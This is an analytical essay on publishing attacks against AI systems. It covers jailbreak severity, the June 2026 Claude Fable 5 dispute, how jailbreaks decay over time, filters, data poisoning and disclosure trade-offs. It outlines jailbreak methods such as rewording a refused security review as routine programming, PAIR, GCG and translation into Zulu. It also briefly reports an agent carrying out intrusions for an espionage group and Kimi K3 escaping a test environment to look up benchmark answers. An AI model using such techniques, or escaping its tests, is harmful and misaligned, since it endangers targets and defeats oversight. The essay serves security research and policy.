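A package of old ideas, such as a phishing kit, can still make attackers more capable. Automation has a similar effect because it lets one person repeat an attack against thousands of targets. Combining familiar techniques in a new way also adds capability when together they achieve something that none achieves alone.

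### Evidence from banned accounts

Records of AI misuse give some idea of how much these effects matter. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques.

Most of the activity was preparation. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% used it for *lateral movement*, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network they had already entered. These accounts also had the highest average risk scores.

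All 13,873 actions fitted a category already in the catalogue, which supports the view that attackers mostly work with known techniques. But this proves little, because having an AI agent link known techniques together can make a serious difference. It did for the most dangerous group in the data, which Guru and colleagues call GTG-1002. The group ran an espionage campaign that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk accounts. Its operators had connected openly available security-testing tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which then scanned networks, collected passwords and keys, and moved between systems largely by itself. People chose the targets and directed the final theft of data.

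The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that some of the increase may reflect better detection. The score combines the attacker's apparent intent and skill, the model's capacity to help, and the actual or possible harm, with extra points for interfaces that make automation easy. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody observed what the same people would have achieved without Claude. The study classifies what they did with the model, but not whether a published jailbreak had helped them do it.

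The evidence weakens the common inference that a release is harmless if each of its parts is already public. It is much less informative about how often publishing an attack on an AI system leads to a crime, and a count of banned accounts doesn't measure that rate.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 a disagreement about uplift took one of the world's most capable AI models offline for more than two weeks. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was public and had strong safeguards against such use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US and UK governments and outside testers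 spent thousands of hours before the launch attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of them. Willison (2026) quotes a description of their report by the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who read it. The researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers reworded the task as routine programming, it complied, and they turned its output into test scripts through a manual, multi-step process. Anthropic later said that the model had identified a number of flaws and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one.

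Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (2026), by Herrera and Nolan, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on Thursday, June 11, during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the matter. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, WIRED reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

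The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive barring access by any foreign national, including those in the United States and those it employed. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

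Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the tasks in the Amazon report. These included Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also warned that if regulators recalled a model for every narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything.

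For the government, much of the problem was how Anthropic had responded. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior White House official told Politico that "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours," a remark also reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

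The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the directive. Semafor linked the controls to concern among officials that an organisation with Chinese connections had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration was also already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

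Many outside specialists sided with Anthropic on the technical point. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's reaction was far out of proportion to the report. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 security leaders, including Bruce Schneier and the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris explained that the signatories thought that whatever the paper contained, it didn't justify taking the tools away from defenders. Others objected to the process. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the directive rested on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed those powers for AI systems that the public uses online. Senator Mark Warner asked whether hostility to Anthropic had played a part, according to CyberScoop. Critics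 also called the controls a licensing regime, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that a recent White House order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Over the following two weeks Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Moussouris was not satisfied with the fix and complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

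Several parties had judged the severity of the finding, but they had not all assessed the same thing. The NSA considered whether someone could get past the safeguards. Anthropic compared the output with what weaker models could produce. The Commerce Department's center tested the safeguards as a whole. The White House and the Commerce Department made the decision, and their letter gave no specifics. Moussouris was an outside expert, but she had received the report from Anthropic.

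The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of uplift. The comparison was Anthropic's own, but it named models that other people could test, and the government published nothing to contradict it. The comparison is weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have unlocked. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security, while Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. If officials believed that a small breach could lead to a larger one, weak output in the first report would not have reassured them. Evidence of low uplift also doesn't address their complaint that Anthropic was too slow to act.

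### Anthropic's draft severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic also opened a channel for researchers to report jailbreaks.

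A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, requires output at the level of a domain expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker must then supply the judgement to sort good answers from bad.
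- *Breadth* is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

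The reviewer adds up the scores and converts the total into a level. The reviewer may raise that level, for instance if a fix is unlikely soon or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it more dangerous, but may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and help with a textbook database attack is rated CJS-0.

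Capability gain is scored first because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they lacked is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and public it is. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the Fable 5 finding would probably get that rating. Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a rule, having just lost its best model for more than two weeks over a jailbreak it considered trivial. The rule is still sound as a definition of uplift. Without it, adding up the other three scores would make a harmless trick look serious merely because it was easy and well known.

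Choosing what to compare with is harder. Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, so each new release can raise the baseline for the next. A series of small steps could each score close to zero while attackers' abilities grew a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to exclude this kind of reasoning when setting publication policy. It makes more sense for deciding which of several reported jailbreaks to fix first. The emphasis on experts is also a drawback, because a jailbreak that brings many beginners up to an ordinary level of skill earns few points for capability gain, though beginners may be the people whose behaviour it changes most.

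Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record events. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021, when about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable, and Apache, which maintains Log4j, released a patch in December. The flaw received the maximum score of 10 on the standard severity scale for software flaws.

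In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks a hypothetical AI model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. Two versions are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw. The jailbreak is severe in both because it gives the attacker a way into a large part of the internet. In a third version, someone gets a present-day model to find the same flaw. The flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak's rating drops to CJS-0. A computer that still runs an old version of Log4j is as vulnerable as before, but the jailbreak no longer adds to the danger.

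The baseline can change quickly in this field. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that, for AI in general, a capability that is advanced today may become a commonplace defensive practice later. A lower capability gain score isn't always good news, because the score drops not only when defenders get scanners that find a flaw but also when attackers get another model that is just as useful to them.

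A jailbreak's discoverability score is 0 while a researcher keeps it confidential and jumps to the maximum on the day of publication. Its capability gain doesn't change until other tools can do the same, which may take days or years. A jailbreak that offers real uplift is therefore most severe just after publication. The Fable 5 case largely avoided that period by accident, because Anthropic and Moussouris described the technique publicly while the model was offline, and the new classifier was in place by the time it came back.

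## How long a published attack stays available and keeps working

Copies of a published attack, the success of its exact input, and the weakness behind it can last for different lengths of time. JailbreakChat was a website that collected universal jailbreaks from early 2023 and let users vote on which ones worked. Its owner stopped maintaining it in 2024, but Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, recovered 76 of its jailbreaks from snapshots in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They then released a dataset built from these jailbreaks, which added another copy.

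Whether old jailbreak prompts still work depends on the model. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried 17 attacks on nine language models, using 160 questions that developers' policies forbid. Three of the attacks were the prompts with the most votes on JailbreakChat. One of those prompts got DeepSeek-V3, the newest model tested, to answer every question but didn't get Llama 3.1 to answer any.

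Llama 3.1 resisted all three popular prompts, but other attacks still got through. These are the shares of questions it answered:

| Form of the request | All 160 questions | Malicious software only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 39% | 0% |
| Each of the three JailbreakChat prompts | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 41% | 30% |
| GCG | 48% | 60% |

In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's replies. GCG, the automated search that Zou and colleagues released in 2023, requires access to the target's parameters. Both look nearly useless in the middle column because Llama 3.1 already answered many of the plain questions, such as requests for help with political campaigning. The last column shows the attacks' effect better, although it covers only ten questions. The popular attack texts no longer worked on this model, but a new search could still find texts that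 did.

GCG also shows that a method's outputs can become less effective while the method itself still works. Zou and colleagues' prompts had succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Chu and colleagues made GCG prompts on one small model and transferred them to GPT-3.5, the prompts succeeded 44% of the time, the same rate as the plain questions. Some of that difference arises because Zou and colleagues had used several models to make their prompts.

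### Who can repair what

*Patchability* is how fully and how quickly a weakness can be repaired in systems already in use, and who can repair it. It depends mainly on who controls the running copies.

The provider of a hosted model can repair it for every user at once by retraining it or changing the filters around it. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate detector that screens each prompt before it reaches the model is much quicker to update. Anthropic chose this kind of repair for Claude Fable 5.

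Filters are best at catching text that resembles known attacks. In tests by Chu and colleagues, a small detector called PromptGuard reduced the success rate of all three JailbreakChat prompts to zero. It also stopped the strongest attack in the study, an automated search that starts from a ready-made jailbreak and had succeeded 87% of the time. But the filters did not remove the underlying weakness. With eight defences running together, PAIR still succeeded 16% of the time, and a method that replaces telltale words with innocent-looking ones succeeded 36%.

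Users of a hosted model may not get the repaired version. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness Over Time* that in 2024, anyone who requested "GPT-4" through OpenAI's API without choosing a version got the one from June 2023, even though later versions were available. Of the four versions they tested, the June version was the weakest against two of the three jailbreak methods.

The maker of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone install it. The trade publication Forkast raised this problem when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Users can quickly remove the safeguards from such a model and copy K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights to other sites. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

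Someone who runs a private copy of an open-weight model may have little use for a published jailbreak, because they can train the model not to refuse. The jailbreak matters more to businesses that build public services on the same model. Those businesses can put filters in front of the model, but each has to do so itself, and some may never hear of the attack.

Devices in the field are often harder to fix than servers. Cylance's customers, for example, had to wait for an update after BlackBerry had fixed its own servers. A camera or a car may also lack the computing power for a more robust model, and its owner may ignore updates or keep using it after the manufacturer stops supplying them. An attack that uses a sticker on the road reaches the car through its cameras, so the manufacturer has no server in between where it could add a filter.

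### A reported vulnerability with no general patch

In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published vulnerability note VU#425163 about a flaw in a way of training models rather than in a product. The note covers classifiers trained by *gradient descent*, the standard procedure for neural networks, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors.

In the CERT/CC note, the loss L(f(θ, x), y) measures how wrong the network f, with parameters θ, is about an input x whose correct label is y. Training adjusts θ to make the average loss small. CERT/CC states that for any network trained this way, an attacker can find an input x′ within a small distance ε of x that the network gives a label of the attacker's choosing. A low average loss offers little protection, probably because the average covers ordinary examples, and a network can do very well on those while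 still mislabeling a slightly altered version of one.

CERT/CC knew of no "specific practical solution" to adversarial examples. It recommended *adversarial training*, which adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training examples. This makes attacks considerably harder but doesn't guarantee safety. It also advised developers to test against known attacks and add other protections around the model. Cleaning up inputs before they reach the model, or hiding the information attackers use to find adversarial examples, fails against an attacker who knows about the defense.

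The examples in the CERT/CC note include speech recognition that transcribes whatever the attacker wants and a Tesla that changed lanes because of stickers on a closed test road. The attacks took anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. CERT/CC notified no vendors, because the note described no particular product, and it left the severity rating fields blank. A vulnerability notice normally specifies which version of a product to install, but this one could only include general advice to developers to be careful.

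Spring and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the note, considered catalogue entries for both algorithms and individual models. A company can fix a fault in an individual model by replacing the model, but if the fault lies in the training procedure, the replacement will probably have it too.

The note probably attributes too much of the problem to gradient descent, since the linear classifier with 1,000 pixels is just as easy to fool if someone chooses its weights by hand. Its examples also show only that many systems failed, which doesn't establish that an attacker can "always" succeed. The note was still sound practical advice, because a developer who had blocked one adversarial image in 2020 had no good reason to think the next search for one would fail.

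### What happened to jailbreaks over time

Shen, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 ChatGPT jailbreak prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 and traced them to 131 communities. Five prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for more than 240 days. It worked when the researchers tested it, but it may not have worked throughout that period. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days.

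A defence against jailbreak prompts goes out of date as people change the prompts. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Piet and colleagues largely kept a jailbreak detector effective against new jailbreaks by retraining it every week. The detector labelled each week's prompts itself, and the researchers added those labels to its training data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for one that was not retrained. Human labels gave no better result. The method worked because jailbreaks changed gradually enough for the detector to recognise most of the new ones.

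The detector would do badly against a completely new kind of attack, so Piet and colleagues built a second system for that case. It takes the wrapper from a suspicious prompt and puts ten known harmful requests into it, one at a time. If a test model's answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the wrapper as a universal jailbreak. The second system missed more of the familiar attacks than the detector did, but it caught some unfamiliar ones that the detector missed.

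These figures probably overstate how well the detector would work on live traffic. For most of the jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues simulated daily use from the votes on JailbreakChat, and they assumed that attackers weren't adapting their prompts to the detector. An attacker who could test wordings against it would probably find ones it misses sooner.

Every two weeks from January 19 to August 30, 2024, Chu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On February 16, OpenAI moved users of GPT-3.5 from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024, and every attack except PAIR began to weaken. The human-written prompts mostly stopped working, while PAIR and two other automated methods, TAP and GPTFuzz, remained relatively effective.

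The effectiveness of attacks on GPT-4 hardly changed in those seven months, which isn't surprising because "GPT-4" meant the June 2023 version the whole time. An attack can keep working for as long as the provider doesn't change the model or its filters.

### Why some studies find steady improvement

Two studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether newer models resist jailbreaks better. Liu and colleagues compared successive GPT, Llama and Qwen models and found no consistent gain in robustness. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks best, and the January 2024 version was weaker. GPT-4o did improve, but the newer large Qwen models, which refused nearly all plain harmful requests, were no safer against optimised attacks. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 jailbreak methods against four Llama and eight GPT models and found that the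 methods succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly when comparing models within a family.

The results differ partly because the teams repeated different things. Liu and colleagues used GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, which adapt their prompts to the model under attack. These are the three methods that Chu and colleagues had found relatively stable through the GPT-3.5 update. Huang and colleagues prepared 660 attack prompts from 60 harmful questions and appear to have used the same prompts on every model. If so, the decline they found mostly shows that developers had learned to stop older prompts, and it is weaker evidence about an attacker who searches for new ones.

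The teams also judged success differently. Huang and colleagues count a jailbreak only if the reply shows an understanding of the harmful question and answers it completely. To compare ways of judging, they collected 330 replies that weren't outright refusals and had people label them. The labelers marked 73 as successful jailbreaks, while 305 met the criteria from *JailbreakRadar*. Many of the extra replies sounded willing but didn't provide what was requested.

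Liu and colleagues took their judging instructions from *JailbreakRadar*, so they may have counted many such empty replies as successes. If newer models often agree to help and then give something useless, the same reply will count as a safeguard failure in one study but not in the other. The comparison is a little unfair to Chu and colleagues, who used a different model as the judge and didn't limit their sample to the hard cases. Their judge agreed with people on 94.84% of 640 randomly chosen replies. Still, the comparison casts doubt on the exact success rates in their study, including the 30% and 60% for malicious software. The zeros for the JailbreakChat prompts are more reliable, because a lenient judge is unlikely to have missed successes.

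Results also depend on which models are tested. The Llama comparison by Liu and colleagues mixes base models with versions tuned for conversation, so some of the differences between generations may have little to do with safety training. Among the nine models that Chu and colleagues tested, attacks had the highest average success rate, 75%, against the newest, DeepSeek-V3. Chu and colleagues suggest that some developers give jailbreaks a low priority. FAR.AI's test in July 2026 found a similar spread among much newer models.

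An old attack can become more effective on newer models. Translating forbidden questions into Zulu succeeded 8% of the time on Llama 2, 14% on Llama 3 and 21% on Llama 3.1. Chu and colleagues think weaker models often can't interpret requests disguised this way. As models learn more languages and codes, they become able to interpret these attacks, and safety training in English may not carry over to those languages and codes.

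Making a model more resistant to attack can make it worse at other tasks. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks best of the three versions tested, but it correctly judged the sentiment of only 18.9% of unaltered sentences, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the other two. It often didn't answer in the required format, which probably explains much of the drop. To test whether safety training can cause such a decline, Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples. It then resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on three of the sets of altered sentences used to test classification.

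The studies by Shen and colleagues, Chu and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues come from overlapping teams at CISPA, a German security research centre, so they aren't fully independent. Their findings and those of Piet and colleagues best support each other on the fairly modest claim that a particular text often stops working when a provider updates its defences, while people and programs that keep producing new texts continue to find some that work.

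### Published attacks as training data

Developers train language models on web text, so a published attack can also persist in a later model's training data, where it may help that model recognise the attack. Llama 3.1 answered 39% of the forbidden questions when they were asked plainly but none when they were placed inside the popular JailbreakChat prompts, so those prompts seem to have triggered the refusals. Chu and colleagues suspect that the developers had trained the model to reject known jailbreak prompts, but they couldn't check this because the makers of these models don't publish their training data.

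The longitudinal studies are harder to interpret because newer models may have seen the test prompts during training. An attack's success rate against such a model can fall even though the model is no better at handling unfamiliar attacks. Liu and colleagues think the models' training data overlapped little with their test data but acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

Training a language model on published attacks can also teach it to write new ones, and some tools do this on purpose with jailbreaks. One of them, MasterKey, succeeded 95% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 but only 5% of the time on Llama 3.1. Its prompts resembled the jailbreaks it was trained on, and models that recognised those jailbreaks usually recognised its prompts too.

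To limit what Kimi K3.1 Pro would learn, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the model's open release in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the uncut data and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3.

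The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But without it, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from better programming in general or from relevant material that the filter missed. Keeping a single paper about an attack out of the training data would presumably make much less difference. The test also concerned flaws in ordinary software, so it doesn't show whether models learn to jailbreak other models from published research.

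Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals fairly easily, but restoring knowledge removed from its training data is harder, because they have to collect the material and teach it to the model. However, much of that material is still online, and a model with internet access may not need to have learned it. Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers on the web. An attacker could also have used another capable open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test.

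### When the altered input can't change

In most of these cases, the attacker acts after the defender. If a published jailbreak fails on today's model, the attacker can edit it and try again. But when people alter their photographs to avoid face recognition, the developers of the recognition system act last.

The tools Fawkes and LowKey protect faces much as Glaze protects an artist's style. People have downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times. Users alter their photographs with one of these tools before posting them, and a face recognition model trained on the altered photographs should then fail to identify the person in a new, unaltered one, such as an image from a security camera. This is *data poisoning*, an attack on the training data rather than on the finished model.

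In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue that tools for altering photographs to defeat facial recognition give users a false sense of security. A user alters a photograph once, before posting it, and a company may copy it soon afterwards. The alteration then has to fool every model the company ever trains on the picture. The company can get the tool and train a model to cope with its alterations. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that the company can also simply wait for better computer vision, then apply it to the photographs it has already stored and undo their protection.

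A user can protect new photographs with a new version of Fawkes but can't change the copies a company already has, and deleting the original posts doesn't remove those copies. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the common description of this contest as an arms race, in which each side answers the other's latest improvement. The protection a user applies before posting has to withstand every method the company later tries, since the company needs only one of them to work.

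As with the photograph, the maker of an open-weight model can't change the copies people have already downloaded, and attackers can keep trying new methods against them for years. Both have to be protected in advance against techniques that don't exist yet, which is one reason to treat a decision to release as irreversible.

Altering a photograph may still protect the person in it for a while. If a company's current facial recognition model fails to recognise a protester, the police may not find that person this month. But the photograph can stay in the company's database, and protection that lasts only until the next model does little for people who fear being identified years later.

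## When publication speeds repair more than it helps attackers

People who favour publishing an attack on a system in use usually rely on three premises:

1. Other people may already have the attack, and silence does nothing to stop them.
2. Publicity makes the developer repair the weakness sooner.
3. The repair reaches users before many attackers have learned to exploit the publication.

Publishing an attack can help attackers more than it speeds repair. If finding the attack took a year of specialist work, the researcher may well be the only person who has it before publication. Publicity won't speed the repair if the developer would have acted just as quickly on a private email, if nobody knows how to fix the weakness, or if the company that made the product no longer exists. A developer under pressure may block only the published example instead of fixing the weakness. The repair may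 also come too late if anyone can copy the attack within hours, or if the fix has to pass through several companies before it reaches a user's device.

### A worked comparison

Whether publication reduces misuse depends on both how much misuse it adds and how much sooner it leads to repair. Suppose people who already know an attack misuse it u times a month, and publication would add v misuses a month. Suppose also that the flaw would be repaired m months after disclosure but would otherwise last M months. Total misuse is then (u + v)m with immediate publication and uM with silence, so publication lowers misuse only if (u + v)m is less than uM.

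Suppose that u = 1, v = 10 and M = 12:

| What the researcher does | Misuse if repair takes 1 month | Misuse if repair takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes immediately | 11 | 22 |
| Tells only the developer, and the notice stays private | 1 | 2 |
| Tells nobody | 12 | 12 |

Publication barely helps if the repair takes one month and does serious harm if it takes two. The break-even point is 12/11 of a month, or about 33 days. If nobody else has the attack, u is zero and no repair is fast enough for publication to help.

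Private notice is much better than publication here, even if the developer takes longer to make the repair. A private report followed by an eleven-month repair leads to the same misuse as publication followed by a one-month repair. Publication therefore reduces misuse relative to private notice only if it makes the repair more than (u + v)/u times as fast, which is eleven times in this example. It easily meets that condition when a developer ignores private reports altogether, because private notice then has no effect.

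The comparison leaves out steps users can take to protect themselves. If a warning led them to switch off a vulnerable feature and this halved the misuse, publication with a two-month repair would result in 11 units of misuse, again slightly better than silence.

Where no repair is possible, the flaw lasts for M months whether or not it is published, so as far as repair time is concerned, publication can only add misuse. It may still have other benefits. Buyers can choose a different product or keep a person in charge of the decision, researchers can start looking for a countermeasure, and people the system has misjudged can challenge it. Most of these benefits require disclosing only that the weakness exists and the general type of attack, not working code. CERT/CC's 2020 note on gradient descent disclosed roughly that much.

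### Do other people already have the attack?

Software security has a long-running dispute about this. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether a researcher who finds a flaw should even report it to the vendor. He assumed that the vendor announces the flaw and releases a patch at the same time. Many users install patches slowly, so the announcement leads to some break-ins, at a cost he called C_pub. If the researcher says nothing, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p_r. The attacker then exploits it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and the public phase begins anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

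p_r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret exploitation does a tenth as much damage as public exploitation, p_r must be above 91%. The argument also applies to private reports, because attackers learn about the flaw from the patch.

Rescorla estimated p_r from public records of when people had found flaws in released software. If researchers were using up a limited supply, they should have found fewer as a program aged, but he saw little sign of this. On the reading most favourable to disclosure, people would find half of the flaws in about two and a half years. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all, in which case p_r would be close to zero. Even if attackers eventually rediscovered every flaw, Rescorla argued, society would gain by postponing the damage. At discount rates of 3% to 12% a year, disclosure now would be worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker were at least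 12% to 52% more costly. He thought this unlikely, but he described his data as being in "quite bad shape". On a mailing list that June, he conceded that how often flaws are independently rediscovered was an open question.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, used Microsoft's security bulletins to measure how often people independently find the same flaw. The bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited outside reporters with finding 182 flaws. At least two people had independently found 14 of these, or 7.7%, before Microsoft released a patch. Ozment suggested that researchers find the same flaws because they use similar tools, concentrate on the small part of a program that matters most for security, and all start looking for a new type of flaw once someone describes it.

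This shows that rediscovery isn't negligible, but it doesn't settle whether disclosure does more good than harm. If 7.7% were the lifetime chance of rediscovery, disclosure would satisfy Rescorla's condition only if secret exploitation did more than 12 times as much damage as public exploitation. But Ozment's figure covers only the time Microsoft took to prepare a patch, which was usually less than three months. If people kept rediscovering flaws at 7.7% every three months, the chance would be about 27% after one year and 80% after five. The true rate probably falls over time, because people find the obvious flaws first. The figure also counts only people who reported to Microsoft, so it leaves out attackers who found the same flaws and didn't report them.

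Later work weakened Rescorla's other claim, that finding flaws hardly reduces their number. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, and found strong statistical evidence of a decrease. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, and found that both became less vulnerable. Both projects are carefully maintained, so the finding may not apply to neglected software.

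AI has made rediscovery much more common for some kinds of software. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, complained that different people were using the same tools to find the same bugs and flooding the project's private security list with duplicates. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes him as writing that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report such bugs on the same day. Nobody has calculated a rediscovery rate from these complaints, but they come from people who handle the reports, and they make Rescorla's low p_r hard to defend for these bugs.

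Rescorla's working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) now describes AI models as very effective at both finding and exploiting software flaws, and judges that the current situation favours attackers. If so, AI would raise both u and v in the worked comparison. Doubling both would leave the break-even repair time for publication unchanged, but would double the misuse whether or not the researcher published.

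### What happened after software disclosures

Some evidence suggests that publicity speeds up repair. Ozment describes a 2004 study by Arora and others in which immediate disclosure made vendors more likely to release a patch and quicker to do so. Attacks also increased in that study, so total harm could still have risen.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attack frequency with *honeypots*, computers that have no legitimate users and exist only to record attacks. They checked the traffic to 14 honeypots against known attack patterns for 328 flaws, in nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were still secret, some were public but had no patch, and some had a patch.

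Arora and colleagues compared the change in attacks on newly published flaws with the change for flaws that stayed secret, to account for general changes in the number of attacks. Publication added 0.74 attacks per machine per day. Patching an already public flaw reduced attacks by 0.48 a day. Patching a secret flaw, which also reveals it, seemed to add 0.25, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The first attack came after an average of 16 days when a flaw was published with a patch, and 40 days when it was published without one. Arora and colleagues infer that patches help attackers work out how to exploit a flaw.

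These results rest on few attacks, as only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any. A different analysis, which ignored the time since release, showed more attacks on public flaws with patches than on those without. The count also includes failed attempts, so it understates the benefit of patches, which make many attempts fail.

The study supports the premise that others may already know about a flaw before it is published. Arora and colleagues recorded 153 cases of a given flaw being attacked in a given period, and the flaw was still secret in 37 of them. In the raw averages, secret flaws drew slightly more attacks than public flaws without a patch, so the tenfold jump in the worked comparison isn't typical of these data. But every flaw in the sample eventually became public, and attackers may have been more likely to use these flaws than ones that were never disclosed.

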